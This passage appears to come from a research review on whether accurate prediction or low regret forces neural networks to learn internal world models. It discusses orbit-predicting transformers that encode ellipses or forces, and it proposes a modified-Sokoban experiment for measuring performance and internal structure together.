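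The orbit results don't contradict the 2025 theorem either. The theorem requires accurate predictions, which this network could make, and doesn't involve forces. The network also had no goals and took no actions. If it had to steer a spacecraft among the planets, its performance might depend on predicting how each engine burst changes the path, and the theorem would be more relevant. Vafa and colleagues refute the stronger idea that accurate prediction is enough for a network to find the simple laws behind its data.

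Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers exact coordinates on simpler orbits, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't grow.

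What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100 positions, their activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). The next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a correction proportional to the force, so a network with only two positions has to calculate something very like the force to predict the next one.

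The transformers with the longer history made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So selection for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces here, and the more general law appeared only when memory was limited. This fits the argument that agent structure depends on limited resources as well as good performance. But the evidence comes from probes, so we don't know that the networks use either the ellipses or the forces to make their predictions.

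### What the experiments measured

To test whether performance forces structure, researchers have to measure both. Most studies have measured only one of them in the form the theorems require:

| Systems | Performance | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents in a random environment (Richens and colleagues) | Regret at each goal depth | The researchers built a model into the agents |
| Agents in a corridor with a fork (Yamin and colleagues) | Success on a task designed to fit their theorem | Memory distinguished the two versions of the world after the agents tried one arm |
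| Sokoban agents | Levels solved | Plans that guide behaviour, and part of a transition model |
| Language models writing couplets | Whether the lines rhyme | Circuits for finding a rhyme |
| Networks predicting orbits | Accuracy, without goals or actions | Ellipses or forces, depending on how much of the past the network sees |

Only the corridor experiment directly supports a theorem, and that theorem is about a distinguishing memory. The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce a working model, but not that good performance requires one. We also can't infer from them how common working models are, because researchers chose this network design after it had already behaved like a planner. We can't infer this from the failures either, since a network that only predicts orbits can't show what a capable agent would lack.

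### Measuring performance and structure together

A modified version of Sokoban would let researchers measure both in the same networks. If the agent could pull boxes as well as push them, it could undo its mistakes, as the 2025 theorem requires. If some squares were slippery, it would have to learn probabilities. Each level would have a goal, such as moving one box to a certain square and then another box to a different square. On a small board, a computer could calculate the best policy, so researchers could measure regret at every goal depth.

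They would train several kinds of network without an explicit model, including some without a place for each square, and save copies throughout training. They would measure each copy's regret on new goals, try to recover the slip probabilities from its choices, and then look inside it for a component that represents those probabilities.

The most informative intervention would be to make the network represent one square as more slippery. If the network has a working model, its choices should change for every goal whose best route crosses that square, and researchers can calculate the expected choices in advance. They should use one set of goals to identify the component to alter and another set to test it. Some tests should involve moves the agent normally avoids, because a model of only the agent's own habits would fail on those.

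To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers would judge which networks are competent by their ordinary performance, before altering any activations. They would also test the method on a network with a built-in planner, where it should find a working model, and on one wired as a look-up table, where it should find none.

The most important comparison is between different kinds of network with the same regret. If nearly all low-regret networks have a working model and most high-regret networks don't, an outside observer could use performance as a guide to structure. If networks with the same regret differ in whether they have a working model, the design of the network matters more than its performance. The look-up table proves that low regret doesn't logically require a working model, but the study could show how often training produces a capable network without one.
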